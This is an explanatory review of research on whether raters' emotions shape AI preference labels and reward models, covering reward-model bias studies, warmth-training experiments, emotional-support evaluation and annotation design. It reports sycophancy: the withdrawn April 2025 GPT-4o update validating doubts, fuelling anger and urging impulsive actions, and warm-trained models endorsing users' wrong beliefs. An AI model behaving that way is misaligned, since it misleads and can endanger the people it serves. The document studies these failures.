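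Human labels can also reflect an AI's judgment. In an account repeated by CWA, a rater on Google's AI projects said that managers told raters to ask Gemini about anything they did not know instead of spending an hour on research. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts lost their jobs for using AI tools. Rushed raters have an obvious reason to use a chatbot, so strain might affect the labels by leading raters to copy the chatbot's preferences, without changing their own.

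It is easier to test whether a judge model passes on its preferences than to test how distress affects raters, because the first test needs no distressed raters. Researchers could have a very validating model and a more reserved one label the same pairs of responses, train two copies of a third model, one on each set of labels, and compare how the copies answer people in distress. Any difference would show that a judge can pass on its preferences, but not that those preferences came from strained raters.

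## Tests of reward models and the April 2025 GPT-4o update

If raters reward responses for the feelings they cause, a reward model trained on their labels should give higher scores to wording that causes those feelings. Anyone with a copy of a reward model can test this without recruiting raters, by giving it responses and checking the scores. The reason for a higher score is harder to identify. A reward model might score warm words higher because raters enjoyed them, because the warm responses in its training data were also better, or because of something it learned before it was trained on any labels.

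### Scoring every one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models that did well on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3, including word fragments, emoji and scraps of code.

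They then compared the scores with two word lists that experts had coded for emotional value. One list marks words as positive or negative, and the other grades them from −5 to 5. With both lists, the models tended to give more positive words higher scores. In eight of the ten models, scores also rose more steeply among positive words than among negative ones, so the models generally separated good from wonderful more sharply than bad from terrible.

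Much of this is to be expected from the question, as Christian and colleagues acknowledge, because "love" is a better answer than "murder" to a request for the greatest thing ever. They therefore also asked for the worst thing ever. Negative words now scored higher, which would not have happened if the reward models simply gave cheerful words higher scores whatever the question. On average, the slope was also steeper among negative words, although only five of the ten models showed this pattern.

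The two questions together could give a rough estimate of any general bias toward positive words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's score rises by 1.0 for each step of positivity when the question asks for the greatest thing and falls by 0.6 when it asks for the worst. If fitting the question affects the score equally in both cases, it accounts for 0.8 per step, and the remaining 0.2 is a bias toward positive words regardless of the question. The same calculation would work with the real slopes.

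The ten models are also not ten independent tests. They came from five developers, and two of those developers built six of them.

A reward model can acquire something like an emotional bias without any rater having felt it. Christian and colleagues found that, even after they allowed for words' emotional value, common words tended to score higher than rare ones in five of the ten models for "greatest" and eight for "worst". People similarly come to like things they have met often, which is known as the mere-exposure effect. The researchers suspect that reward models' preference for common words is left over from pretraining, when a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

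Some models also gave very low scores to words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that these words turn up disproportionately in unsafe or rejected responses in the training data. If so, a word can get a low score because of the responses it appears in, and cheerful words could get high scores in the same way.

Raters usually compare paragraphs, not one-word answers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a test closer to ordinary use. It takes response pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference and alters one irrelevant attribute at a time, such as emotional tone, while keeping the quality of the work the same. If a judge changes its verdict, it must be reacting to the alteration. The test was designed for AI judges, but *BiasReducer* (2026) also applies the test's tone examples to reward models. This is a much better way to find out whether a reward model favours a tone,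 though it cannot show where that preference came from.

Researchers can also look inside a reward model. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built one whose score is a weighted sum of features, each responding to a particular kind of text. A feature that GPT-4o labelled "guidance and support" had a weight of +0.00036, about the same as a feature for numerical calculation. Both "Take care!" and a sentence about narrative technique activated it, so it is only partly about comfort. The weight alone doesn't determine the feature's overall effect, which also depends on how often and how strongly it is active.

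### Love, freedom and the base model

The token-scoring experiment suggested that the choice of base model, the language model from which a reward model is built, affects the reward model's scores. Two of the reward models had the same developer and the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest and the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

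Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using the same ten reward models and 54 versions of the question. They used a psychological word list that separates communion (words about relationships, such as "family" and "friends") from agency (words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills"). Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher than Llama-based models did, and agency words lower. The differences were medium-sized (d between 0.40 and 0.43). On average, a Gemma-based model's ten highest-ranked answers included five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for Llama-based models.

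The researchers found the same split in the Gemma and Llama language models themselves. When asked for the greatest thing ever, Gemma was relatively more likely to produce communion words and Llama to produce agency words. This was true of both the instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained to behave as assistants, and the versions that had only been pretrained. Raters' labels could have influenced the instruction-tuned versions but not the pretrained ones, so the labels can't be the original source of the difference.

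A second method treats the gap between two language models as if it were itself a reward. In the ideal solution described earlier, training multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Running this backwards gives the reward that would turn one model into the other:

r = β × ln(q / p) + a constant for the prompt

Here p is a word's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. The raw ratio gives too much importance to junk that neither model would ever write, so Christian and colleagues weight it by the average of the two probabilities:

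score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

A word whose probability rises from 10% under one model to 60% under the other scores about 0.63. A string that goes from one in a trillion to one in a billion scores practically zero, even though the ratio between its probabilities is much larger. When the researchers compared a small Llama model with a small Gemma model, "Freedom" ranked first among about 85,500 shared tokens and "Love" ranked second from last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also ranked above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

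Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical settings and data. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two models narrowed early on, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. The Gemma-based model had raised its scores for words like "choice" and the Llama-based one for words like "families", so the same labels moved the two models closer together.

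With a different dataset, roughly 100,000 preferences seemed enough to remove most of the gap. But reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both of the others after 100,000. Another developer's pair of reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 preferences. That developer, though, had used a technique meant to preserve the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings.

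These results make pretraining a rival explanation for any emotional preference in a reward model. If a reward model scored tender replies above practical ones, researchers might blame lonely raters, or strained ones of the kind Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe, when the base model already had the same preference. At a minimum, they would need to test the base model for it before preference training. Even a preference that appeared only during preference training might not come from people, because open datasets, like the one used for Tulu 3, can contain labels from AI judges.

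Still, the finding concerns which good things a model scores higher, and "freedom" is a positive word too. Both families might give cheerful language higher scores, and a comparison between them would miss this. The finding also doesn't rule out an effect of raters' feelings, because Christian and colleagues held the labels fixed and varied the base model. Testing for that effect would require training copies of one base model on the same pairs of responses, labelled by raters in different emotional states.

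### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. People often cite the episode as proof that a chatbot trained on human approval will learn to please, and OpenAI's account supports part of that claim.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, describes a model that tried to please users by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's concerns included safety risks,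 among them risks to mental health and emotional over-reliance on the chatbot.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says it trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the weight of each affects the result. It believes the changes together weakened its primary signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

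Giving the thumbs signal more weight could teach the chatbot to flatter even if neither the users nor the primary signal changed. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 1.0 above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 1.5 above the candid one. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the candid reply leads by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If each signal has half, the flattering reply leads by 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

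OpenAI's tests before it released the April 2025 GPT-4o update did not include one for sycophancy. Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

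The user trial was a weak safeguard for another reason. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among its measures in such trials, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and it had just added thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to the model's training. A model that had learned to get thumbs-ups would be expected to do well on that measure whether or not its answers had improved.

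### What the GPT-4o case establishes about feeling

OpenAI established that the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, that the update included the new thumbs signal, and that early users liked the result. It was much more tentative about the cause, calling its explanation an "early assessment", saying that each change "may have played a part", and describing user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift. Neither of its statements reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases.

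Neither statement includes data on what users felt when they pressed the button, and a thumbs-up is as ambiguous as a vote in Chatbot Arena. The experiments on validation make it plausible that some users gave a thumbs-up because they enjoyed being told they were right, but this is an inference from studies of other people using other chatbots.

The feedback also came from ordinary users rather than paid raters, and they rated a single reply instead of choosing between two. A cheerful user might approve of almost anything, but in the ideal case where that mood raises the reward of every possible reply equally, its effect cancels out, as it does in a pairwise label. A more serious problem is that users choose when to give feedback. If they do so mostly when a reply has moved or annoyed them, the feedback will overrepresent strong reactions. OpenAI does not explain how it turned the clicks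 into a reward, or whether it corrected for this possible bias.

OpenAI also does not say what its primary reward signal was based on. If it came partly from paid raters' labels, those raters were discouraging flattery while the chatbot's users encouraged it. This would fit Cox's later report that OpenAI's contractors were training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This suggests that the appeal of supportive replies can wear off. A user may give one a thumbs-up but find a week of them tiresome or disturbing. OpenAI wrote that sycophantic conversations can be uncomfortable and distressing. Feelings can also be a good guide to quality, as when the testers' unease pointed to a fault that the measurements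 missed.

### Training models to be warm

If raters' feelings do make a chatbot warmer, whether this matters depends partly on whether warmth does harm. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested this on five models: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained each model to imitate the rewritten replies. They tested the warm models and the originals on questions with known answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

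The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was largest for medicine (8.6 points) and smallest for trivia (4.9). The increases given in the paper's abstract, 10 to 30 points, are larger than the average for any of the four tasks.

The researchers also added remarks to the questions. Some expressed an emotion or admiration for the chatbot, and others suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

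| Question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| As written | 7.4 |
| With admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.2 |
| With sadness | 11.9 |
| With a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| With a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several regressions, so small differences between the rows mean little. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to endorse a user's wrong belief.

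Ibrahim and colleagues tried to rule out other causes. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

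As the most important control, the researchers trained cold versions of three of the five models on the same conversations, but with direct, emotionally neutral replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of comparisons. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher explain in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, that they made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual mistakes GPT-4o introduced when it first rewrote the replies would probably have ended up in both sets, so they are unlikely to explain the difference.

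The earlier version also reproduces GPT-4o's instructions for the rewriting, which were to use caring language, offer reassurance, and acknowledge and validate the user's feelings. So the models learned validation along with a friendly tone, and the validation may account for some of the extra agreement with wrong beliefs. A model that learned only to sound cheerful might do less harm.

### A dispute over the cause

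Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) later questioned whether warmth was responsible at all. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, they argue that any training on these old ChatGPT conversations may damage a model, because the conversations differ so much from the test questions. They assembled 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three smaller models, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, on either the original replies or warm rewritings. The table shows their results, averaged across the three models, on tests that both groups of researchers used.

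| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76.3% | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 56.3% | 49.3% | 49.7% |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 64.3% | 59.3% | 59.0% |

Accuracy fell by about the same amount whether or not the replies were warm. This conflicts with the results for the cold models, which had also learned from these conversations but mostly kept their accuracy, possibly because GPT-4o wrote the cold replies, which may have been tidier and better suited to factual questions than the originals. Shi and colleagues also used nearly ten times as many conversations, which gave the models more opportunity to learn bad habits.

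The tests also differed, as Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for misconceptions and medicine, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had the models answer in their own words. A warm model may pick the right answer from a list but soften or omit it when talking to someone who is upset. The original experiment gives this idea some support, since its warm models mostly did well on standard tests and their errors increased most when users were sad or mistaken.

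Another experiment by Shi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples to match the tests, and compared uniformly warm replies with replies whose tone suited the subject. This time, warm training barely affected accuracy on common misconceptions. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the average honesty score fell from 0.50 to 0.35 with warm replies, and was 0.52 with the varied tone. Warmth may therefore harm a model's honesty more than its knowledge, and matching the tone to the task may avoid much of that harm.

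None of these experiments involved preference labels or a reward model. The researchers changed the chatbots directly, by giving them warm text to imitate, so the results concern the harms of warmth in a chatbot that already has it. They do suggest that a preference for a warm tone might affect more than tone. If raters favoured warmth only when two responses were equally accurate, their labels would contain no preference for errors, but a chatbot that became warmer as a result might still become less willing to correct people.

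Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why warmth and accuracy might conflict. Raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness during the models' original training, so that making a model warmer also brings back other habits it learned then. Or models may have learned the conflict during pretraining, from text in which people often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings. Testing pretrained models that were never trained on raters' preferences could help separate the two explanations. If warmth training made those models just as inaccurate, raters would be an unlikely cause.

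## Emotional support, where feeling may be part of quality

In those experiments, warmth did harm by making correct answers less likely. People who turn to a chatbot in distress may not be looking for an answer, and making them feel better may be much of a reply's purpose.

Suppose a nursing student writes that she has failed her final exam for the second time, hasn't told her parents, and feels sick whenever her phone rings. A comforting reply might be, "Failing twice after all that work would shake anyone. Of course you dread the phone. You don't have to fix this tonight." A practical reply might be, "I'm sorry. Ask the exam office tomorrow when you can resit, then text your parents so that you can stop dreading their call."

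A rater finds the comforting reply moving and chooses it. In the baking example, the same choice was wrong because the warm answer would have ruined the cake. It is harder to call the choice wrong here, since comforting the student may be one of the things a good reply should do.

### Why the rater's choice counts

Whether the label is a mistake depends on why the developer asked the rater. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible reasons and argues that developers rarely state theirs.

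Under the extension model, raters stand in for the designers and judge cases the designers don't have time for. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and selected raters partly for agreeing with them. The rater who chose the comforting reply is then right only if the designers would have chosen it too. If the designers wanted replies to move quickly to next steps, they can overrule the label, however strongly the rater felt.

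Under the evidence model, raters know something that the designers don't. This may be a fact, such as whether nursing students can usually resit twice, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find the practical reply cold. A rater's feeling is then a kind of measurement. It gives quite a lot of evidence about how other people would react, but none about resit rules. Coyne places Bai and colleagues under this model, since they let crowdworkers interpret helpfulness for themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

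Under the authority model, raters' choices count because of who the raters are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" that represents the public and whose decisions give the company a reason to act even when it disagrees. Voters don't have to justify their votes, so a choice based on feeling could count as much as a reasoned one. But neither a lone rater nor a group of crowdworkers who happened to sign up has this authority. Even a representative panel's passing mood probably doesn't deserve such deference. If its members chose comfort because they had slept badly, they would commit the company to a preference they might not hold the next day.

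The table applies the models to feeling and gives the checks that Coyne thinks suit each one.

| Why the choice counts | When feeling makes the label misleading | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|
| It extends the designers' judgment | The designers would have chosen differently | Agreement with the designers' own labels |
| It is evidence about a fact | The feeling has no connection to the fact | Raters' expertise, agreement between raters |
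| It is evidence about a community's views | The community would feel differently | Representative raters, with the split in their votes preserved |
| The raters have authority | The raters don't represent the public, or the feeling has nothing to do with the question | Random selection of raters |

Coyne warns that vague instructions leave raters to choose their own standard. One might prefer the reply the company seems to want, another the reply that would help the student, and a third the reply they would like to receive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that raters may also disagree about whether "helpful" means informative or supportive. The dataset would record all these choices in the same way.

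### The case for counting comfort

The student wrote about dread and asked no question about resits. If the aim is to ease that dread, easing it makes a reply better, just as the correct multiplier made the baking answer better. On this view, a developer who removed the influence of comfort from the labels would remove part of what the labels should measure.

Comfort can also help in practical ways. *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) quotes users of a chatbot designed to help people see a stressful situation differently. One valued its validation as a sign that "there isn't something I'm missing", which is information as well as reassurance. Another said it validated their feelings and guided them even when they were reluctant to think about a solution. The student may be more willing to call the exam office once she feels less ashamed. However,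 one participant wished the chatbot had challenged them.

It is far from certain that the practical reply does more good in the long run. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a personal problem or their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. The problem group's well-being was slightly lower than the hobby group's straight after the conversation, and by the follow-up there was no detectable difference.

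If advice brings no lasting gain in well-being, immediate relief looks more valuable. But Luettgau and colleagues compared advice with small talk, not comfort, and few of their participants were in crisis. A general measure of well-being could also miss a specific benefit. If the deadline to register for a resit is Friday, the practical reply could save the student a year without making her happier this month.

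### Ratings, relief and later benefit

The strongest objection is that a rater may like a comforting reply that doesn't help the student. The student may not feel what the rater feels. Even if she likes the reply, it may not relieve her distress, and any relief may not last.

An older experiment suggests that liking a message is separate from feeling better. In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, Batenburg and Das (2014) had 115 people, mostly students, write about a stressful event. Some then received a message, supposedly from another participant. In one version, the sender said the event must have been intense and expressed understanding. In the other, the sender admired how the writer had dealt with the event and said it was important to learn from such experiences.

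Participants rated the two messages almost identically for how appropriate, pleasant and supportive they were (3.21 and 3.17 out of 5). But among those who had written about their deepest emotions, negative emotion averaged 1.64 out of 5 after the message about learning, 2.35 after the comforting message and 2.19 after no message. Ratings of the messages barely correlated with how people felt (0.09).

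This is a serious problem even if comfort is all that matters, because the ratings did not identify the message that left people feeling better. But the evidence is weak. Each of those three averages comes from about 18 people, and the messages made no significant difference among participants who had instead written about the event's challenges and opportunities. The message about learning also complimented the writer, which may have lifted their mood more than the new perspective did.

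Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for longer, randomly assigning 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of five versions of a Llama model every weekday for four weeks. They created the versions by adjusting the model's internal workings. The versions ranged from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking, which meant using humour, simulating emotion and showing signs of personal interest in the user.

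In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. The relationship-seeking versions also improved people's mood more after each conversation, by 2.5 points on average, but this benefit shrank too. After a month, the two groups' emotional and social health did not differ detectably. A developer who collected labels only from first conversations would overestimate how appealing the relationship-seeking versions are to people who use them regularly.

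Ratings of helpfulness, by contrast, barely differed between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions (0.2 points), and the difference didn't change significantly over the month. People could evidently enjoy a chatbot more without judging it more useful. But friendliness is different from comfort, and Kirk and colleagues did not compare comfort with advice. Short-term relief can also be valuable, as one night's sleep would be to the student even if it made no difference to her health a month later.

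Sometimes immediate appeal and later benefit go together. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a chatbot that encourages people to re-examine their beliefs about a breakup. Asked right after the session whether they would recommend it, users gave it 7.92 out of 10, while a control group who had only completed surveys in an app gave that app 5.80. A week later, 55.7% of the chatbot's users who responded reported a sudden insight, compared with 22.8% of the control group. These are differences between groups, so they don't show that the people who liked the chatbot most also gained most from it.

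### Recipients, observers and clinicians

Most paid raters read replies meant for somebody else. This may make them poor judges, depending on what they are supposed to judge.

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had communication experts and crowdworkers rate the support that people gave one another in 200 text conversations. The people who received the support also rated some of the conversations. Crowdworkers agreed with these recipients more than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. If quality means how supported the recipient felt, crowdworkers may be better judges than experts.

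A less flattering explanation, from Kumar and colleagues, is that recipients and crowdworkers both tend to give high ratings out of politeness. The kappa they used rises when two groups favour the same part of the scale, even if neither judges the messages carefully. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 measures. In one conversation, the supporter responded to someone's trouble by saying that everyone wishes things were different. The experts considered this dismissive, but one crowdworker thought it validated the person's emotions.

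*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compared how clinically trained raters and members of the public rated GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. The model answered each post in three ways: with no persona, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Chi and colleagues distinguished soothing a person from endorsing their view of what happened. For example, "Of course you dread the phone" soothes the student, while "Your examiners were out to fail you" endorses an explanation the chatbot cannot check.

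Two clinically trained raters judged 60 of the replies, and 94 American adults each read one post and its three replies. When both trained raters identified a form of endorsement, a majority of the lay raters noticed it in only 18 of 30 cases (60%). The lay raters found the three types of reply about equally helpful, with ratings of 2.73 for no persona, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. In the full set of nearly 9,000 replies, the friend persona endorsed users' views more often than the therapist persona did.

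Chi and colleagues conclude that evaluations based on preference have a blind spot for endorsement. The detection result supports this, though 30 cases is a small sample and the trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement (kappa of 0.40). The helpfulness ratings are weaker evidence. In the full set, the friend persona agreed with the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist persona did. If the gap was the same among the replies that people rated, and raters took half a point off each reply that agreed with the user's explanation, the friend persona's average would fall by only 0.07 points relative to the therapist's, too little for this experiment to detect. Endorsement also isn't always a fault, since some people who complain of unfair treatment are right.

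The therapist persona was more soothing than the model with no persona, yet endorsed users' views slightly less. Comfort can also go together with advice. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), 431 people read accounts of verbal harassment and replies to them, and rated AI replies higher than those from human experts for both emotional validation and focus on action. A single reply could console the nursing student and mention the exam office, but a rater comparing the two example replies has to choose between them.

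The recipient's own rating also depends on more than the reply itself. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Among the 944 people in the analysis, only those who had wanted an AI rated its support above a person's. A stranger reading the transcript would not have been given or denied the conversation partner they wanted.

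### Feeling as evidence about the aim

These results make it hard to accept or reject all rater feelings as evidence of quality. It is more useful to consider each feeling separately. A feeling is evidence that a response serves the task's aim if responses that serve the aim produce it more often than responses that don't.

Suppose that half of all comforting replies would ease the student's dread, and that a rater finds 70% of those moving and 30% of the others. A reply that moves the rater then has a 70% chance of easing her dread, up from 50%. If the aim is instead to get her to arrange a resit, and raters find replies moving equally often whether or not they achieve this, the rater's reaction doesn't change the estimate. A background mood, such as one caused by a bad night, is not evidence for either aim, because it is unrelated to how a reply would affect the student.

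The test can't determine how much comfort should count relative to advice. Coyne argues that when reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the matter, either the designers or raters who represent the public should decide. But the chatbot could ask the student what she wants from the conversation, and she arguably has a better claim to decide that than either group.

A reassuring answer to a medical question can easily be wrong. Suppose someone who has missed a tablet asks whether to take two, and doubling the dose of that drug would be dangerous. "Don't worry, just double up" may be more reassuring than "No, ask a pharmacist", but a lay rater's relief is no evidence that it is correct. Coyne uses medication dosage as an example of a factual matter, for which developers should choose raters with relevant knowledge. A pharmacist's alarm at the first answer would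 be good evidence that it is wrong, because experience has taught pharmacists to feel alarmed by dangerous doses. Relief matters only in deciding how to word the correct answer for a frightened patient.

Amusement is nearly the whole aim of a joke, so removing its influence from the label would leave little to judge except spelling and originality. The rater still has to resemble the audience, since an adult's boredom is weak evidence about a joke for six-year-olds. A rater who laughs at everything because of a good mood provides no evidence about the joke. An unpleasant tone does not count against a joke if the user asked for it, as with the "roast me" requests in Chatbot Arena. If 60% of a suitable audience laughs, that percentage is worth recording, because a label that records only the majority's view would make it look as if everyone found the joke funny.

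Criticism is the hardest case because both good and bad replies can hurt. A job applicant who asks for honest comments on a cover letter may feel hurt because the comments were needlessly cruel, or because they correctly identified the letter's main weakness. An independent rater won't feel the same hurt, which probably makes it easier to judge whether the criticism is right but harder to predict whether the applicant will read to the end. The experiments on validation suggest that the applicant would tend to underrate the reply at first. The applicant's opinion after rewriting the letter would be better evidence of whether the criticism helped.

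## Annotation designs that try to separate felt appeal from quality

A developer may decide that a rater's amusement should count towards a label but a rater's relief should not. Ordinary preference labels don't allow this, because they look the same whether the rater liked a response or checked it. Developers could collect labels in ways that distinguish liking from checking, and some researchers have tried to correct labels after collection.

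### Asking about appeal and quality separately

The simplest change is to ask raters separate questions, such as which response is more accurate and then which was more pleasant to read. The developer could train on the accuracy answers alone, or also include the pleasantness answers at a chosen weight. This helps only if liking a response doesn't affect how a rater judges its accuracy.

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 raters score AI responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness correlated 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence, 0.18 with complexity and 0.06 with verbosity. Raters could apparently report that a response was long without counting that for or against it. None of the five questions was about appeal, but the high correlation between helpfulness and correctness suggests that it may be hard to get two separate judgments of merit from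 one person.

Much of the correlation between helpfulness and correctness is legitimate, since a wrong answer seldom helps, but it is too strong to come from the responses alone. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 rater, measured against the others, at 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.63 for correctness. Averaging three raters raises this to about 0.83. If a rater's errors on the two questions were unrelated, the averages could correlate at no more than about 0.83. Wang and colleagues report higher agreement for their final dataset, which would raise this limit to 0.92, but the actual correlation exceeds that too. So raters who scored a response's correctness higher than their colleagues did probably tended to score its helpfulness higher as well. Either a halo effect or a single overlooked factual error would produce this pattern.

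Other datasets have much weaker correlations. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.17 between correctness and completeness across 11,892 responses, but 0.63 between practicality and safety. A weak correlation doesn't prove that raters judged the attributes separately, because careless scoring can also produce one.

It is more informative to change one attribute and see whether ratings of another change. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark whether responses contained each of ten kinds of error, and included some decoys that the same model had written for a different request. A decoy is less relevant to the request, but its facts are no less true, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still reported more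 factual errors and self-contradictions in the decoys. They did not report more repetition or bad formatting, so the effect was limited to some kinds of error. The researchers suspect that people form a quick impression of a response and let it guide their detailed marks.

One precaution is to assign different questions to different annotators. Hosking and colleagues had one group mark errors and another rate overall quality. In *EmoStance* (2026), annotators compared pairs of AI responses and answered one question per item, such as which response was more specific to the context or which did better on "felt responded". If one group judges accuracy and another judges appeal, one person's liking for a response can't influence both judgments. But the accuracy group still reads the warm wording, so its judgments can still err in favor of the warmer response.

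Appeal is also hard to rate consistently. In *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (2026), groups of three people rated how strongly short claims were framed to evoke emotion. Their ratings correlated at only 0.37, and kappa for the type of emotional appeal was 0.28. Such low agreement is a problem for measuring tone, which is a property of the text. It would matter much less for measuring felt appeal, since the same claim may stir one reader and not another. Developers therefore need to decide which of the two they are asking about and word the question accordingly. In their rubric for AI judges of emotional support, Chi and colleagues asked about the text, instructing the judges to describe what a reply does and not to adjust the score for whether it suited the situation.

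Detailed scoring may weaken superficial preferences, though the evidence is slight. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compares two datasets labelled by GPT-4. In one, GPT-4 gave an overall preference, and bold text appeared in 43% of preferred responses but 17% of rejected ones. In the other, GPT-4 first scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and the figures were 3.2% and 2.6%. But the two datasets used responses from different chatbots, and few responses in the second used bold at all. The comparison is also little evidence about human raters, because the judge was an AI.

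Developers can also ask raters to explain their preferences in writing. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which instructed raters to focus on substance, reports that 5.9% of reasons mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned sycophantic qualities. The paper takes this as a sign that the instructions worked. That may be right, but raters who know they should ignore charm also know not to give it as a reason. Raters can also misjudge what swayed them, as the students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment did. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues found words associated with correctness in 49.4% of reasons, which shows what vocabulary raters use but not what drew them to a response.

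### Assertive answers that seemed more factual

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether tone affects how crowdworkers mark accuracy. They gave chatbots hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain, then compared crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful check of 300 examples for each kind of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in authoritative responses and fewer in cautious ones. Cautious responses contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, partly because they were shorter, but crowdworkers reported more errors in them.

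The chatbots in this experiment are long out of date, but the finding is about human readers, so it is still relevant to any annotation form with an accuracy rating. A developer who trained only on accuracy scores would reward confidence along with truth. Overall quality ratings also rose with perceived assertiveness (r = 0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assured.

No one measured how the crowdworkers felt, and they may have taken a confident manner as evidence of knowledge without feeling much. The hidden instructions also changed more than tone. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% among the cautious responses. The researchers left refusals out of their main analysis, but the remaining responses still differed in length and content.

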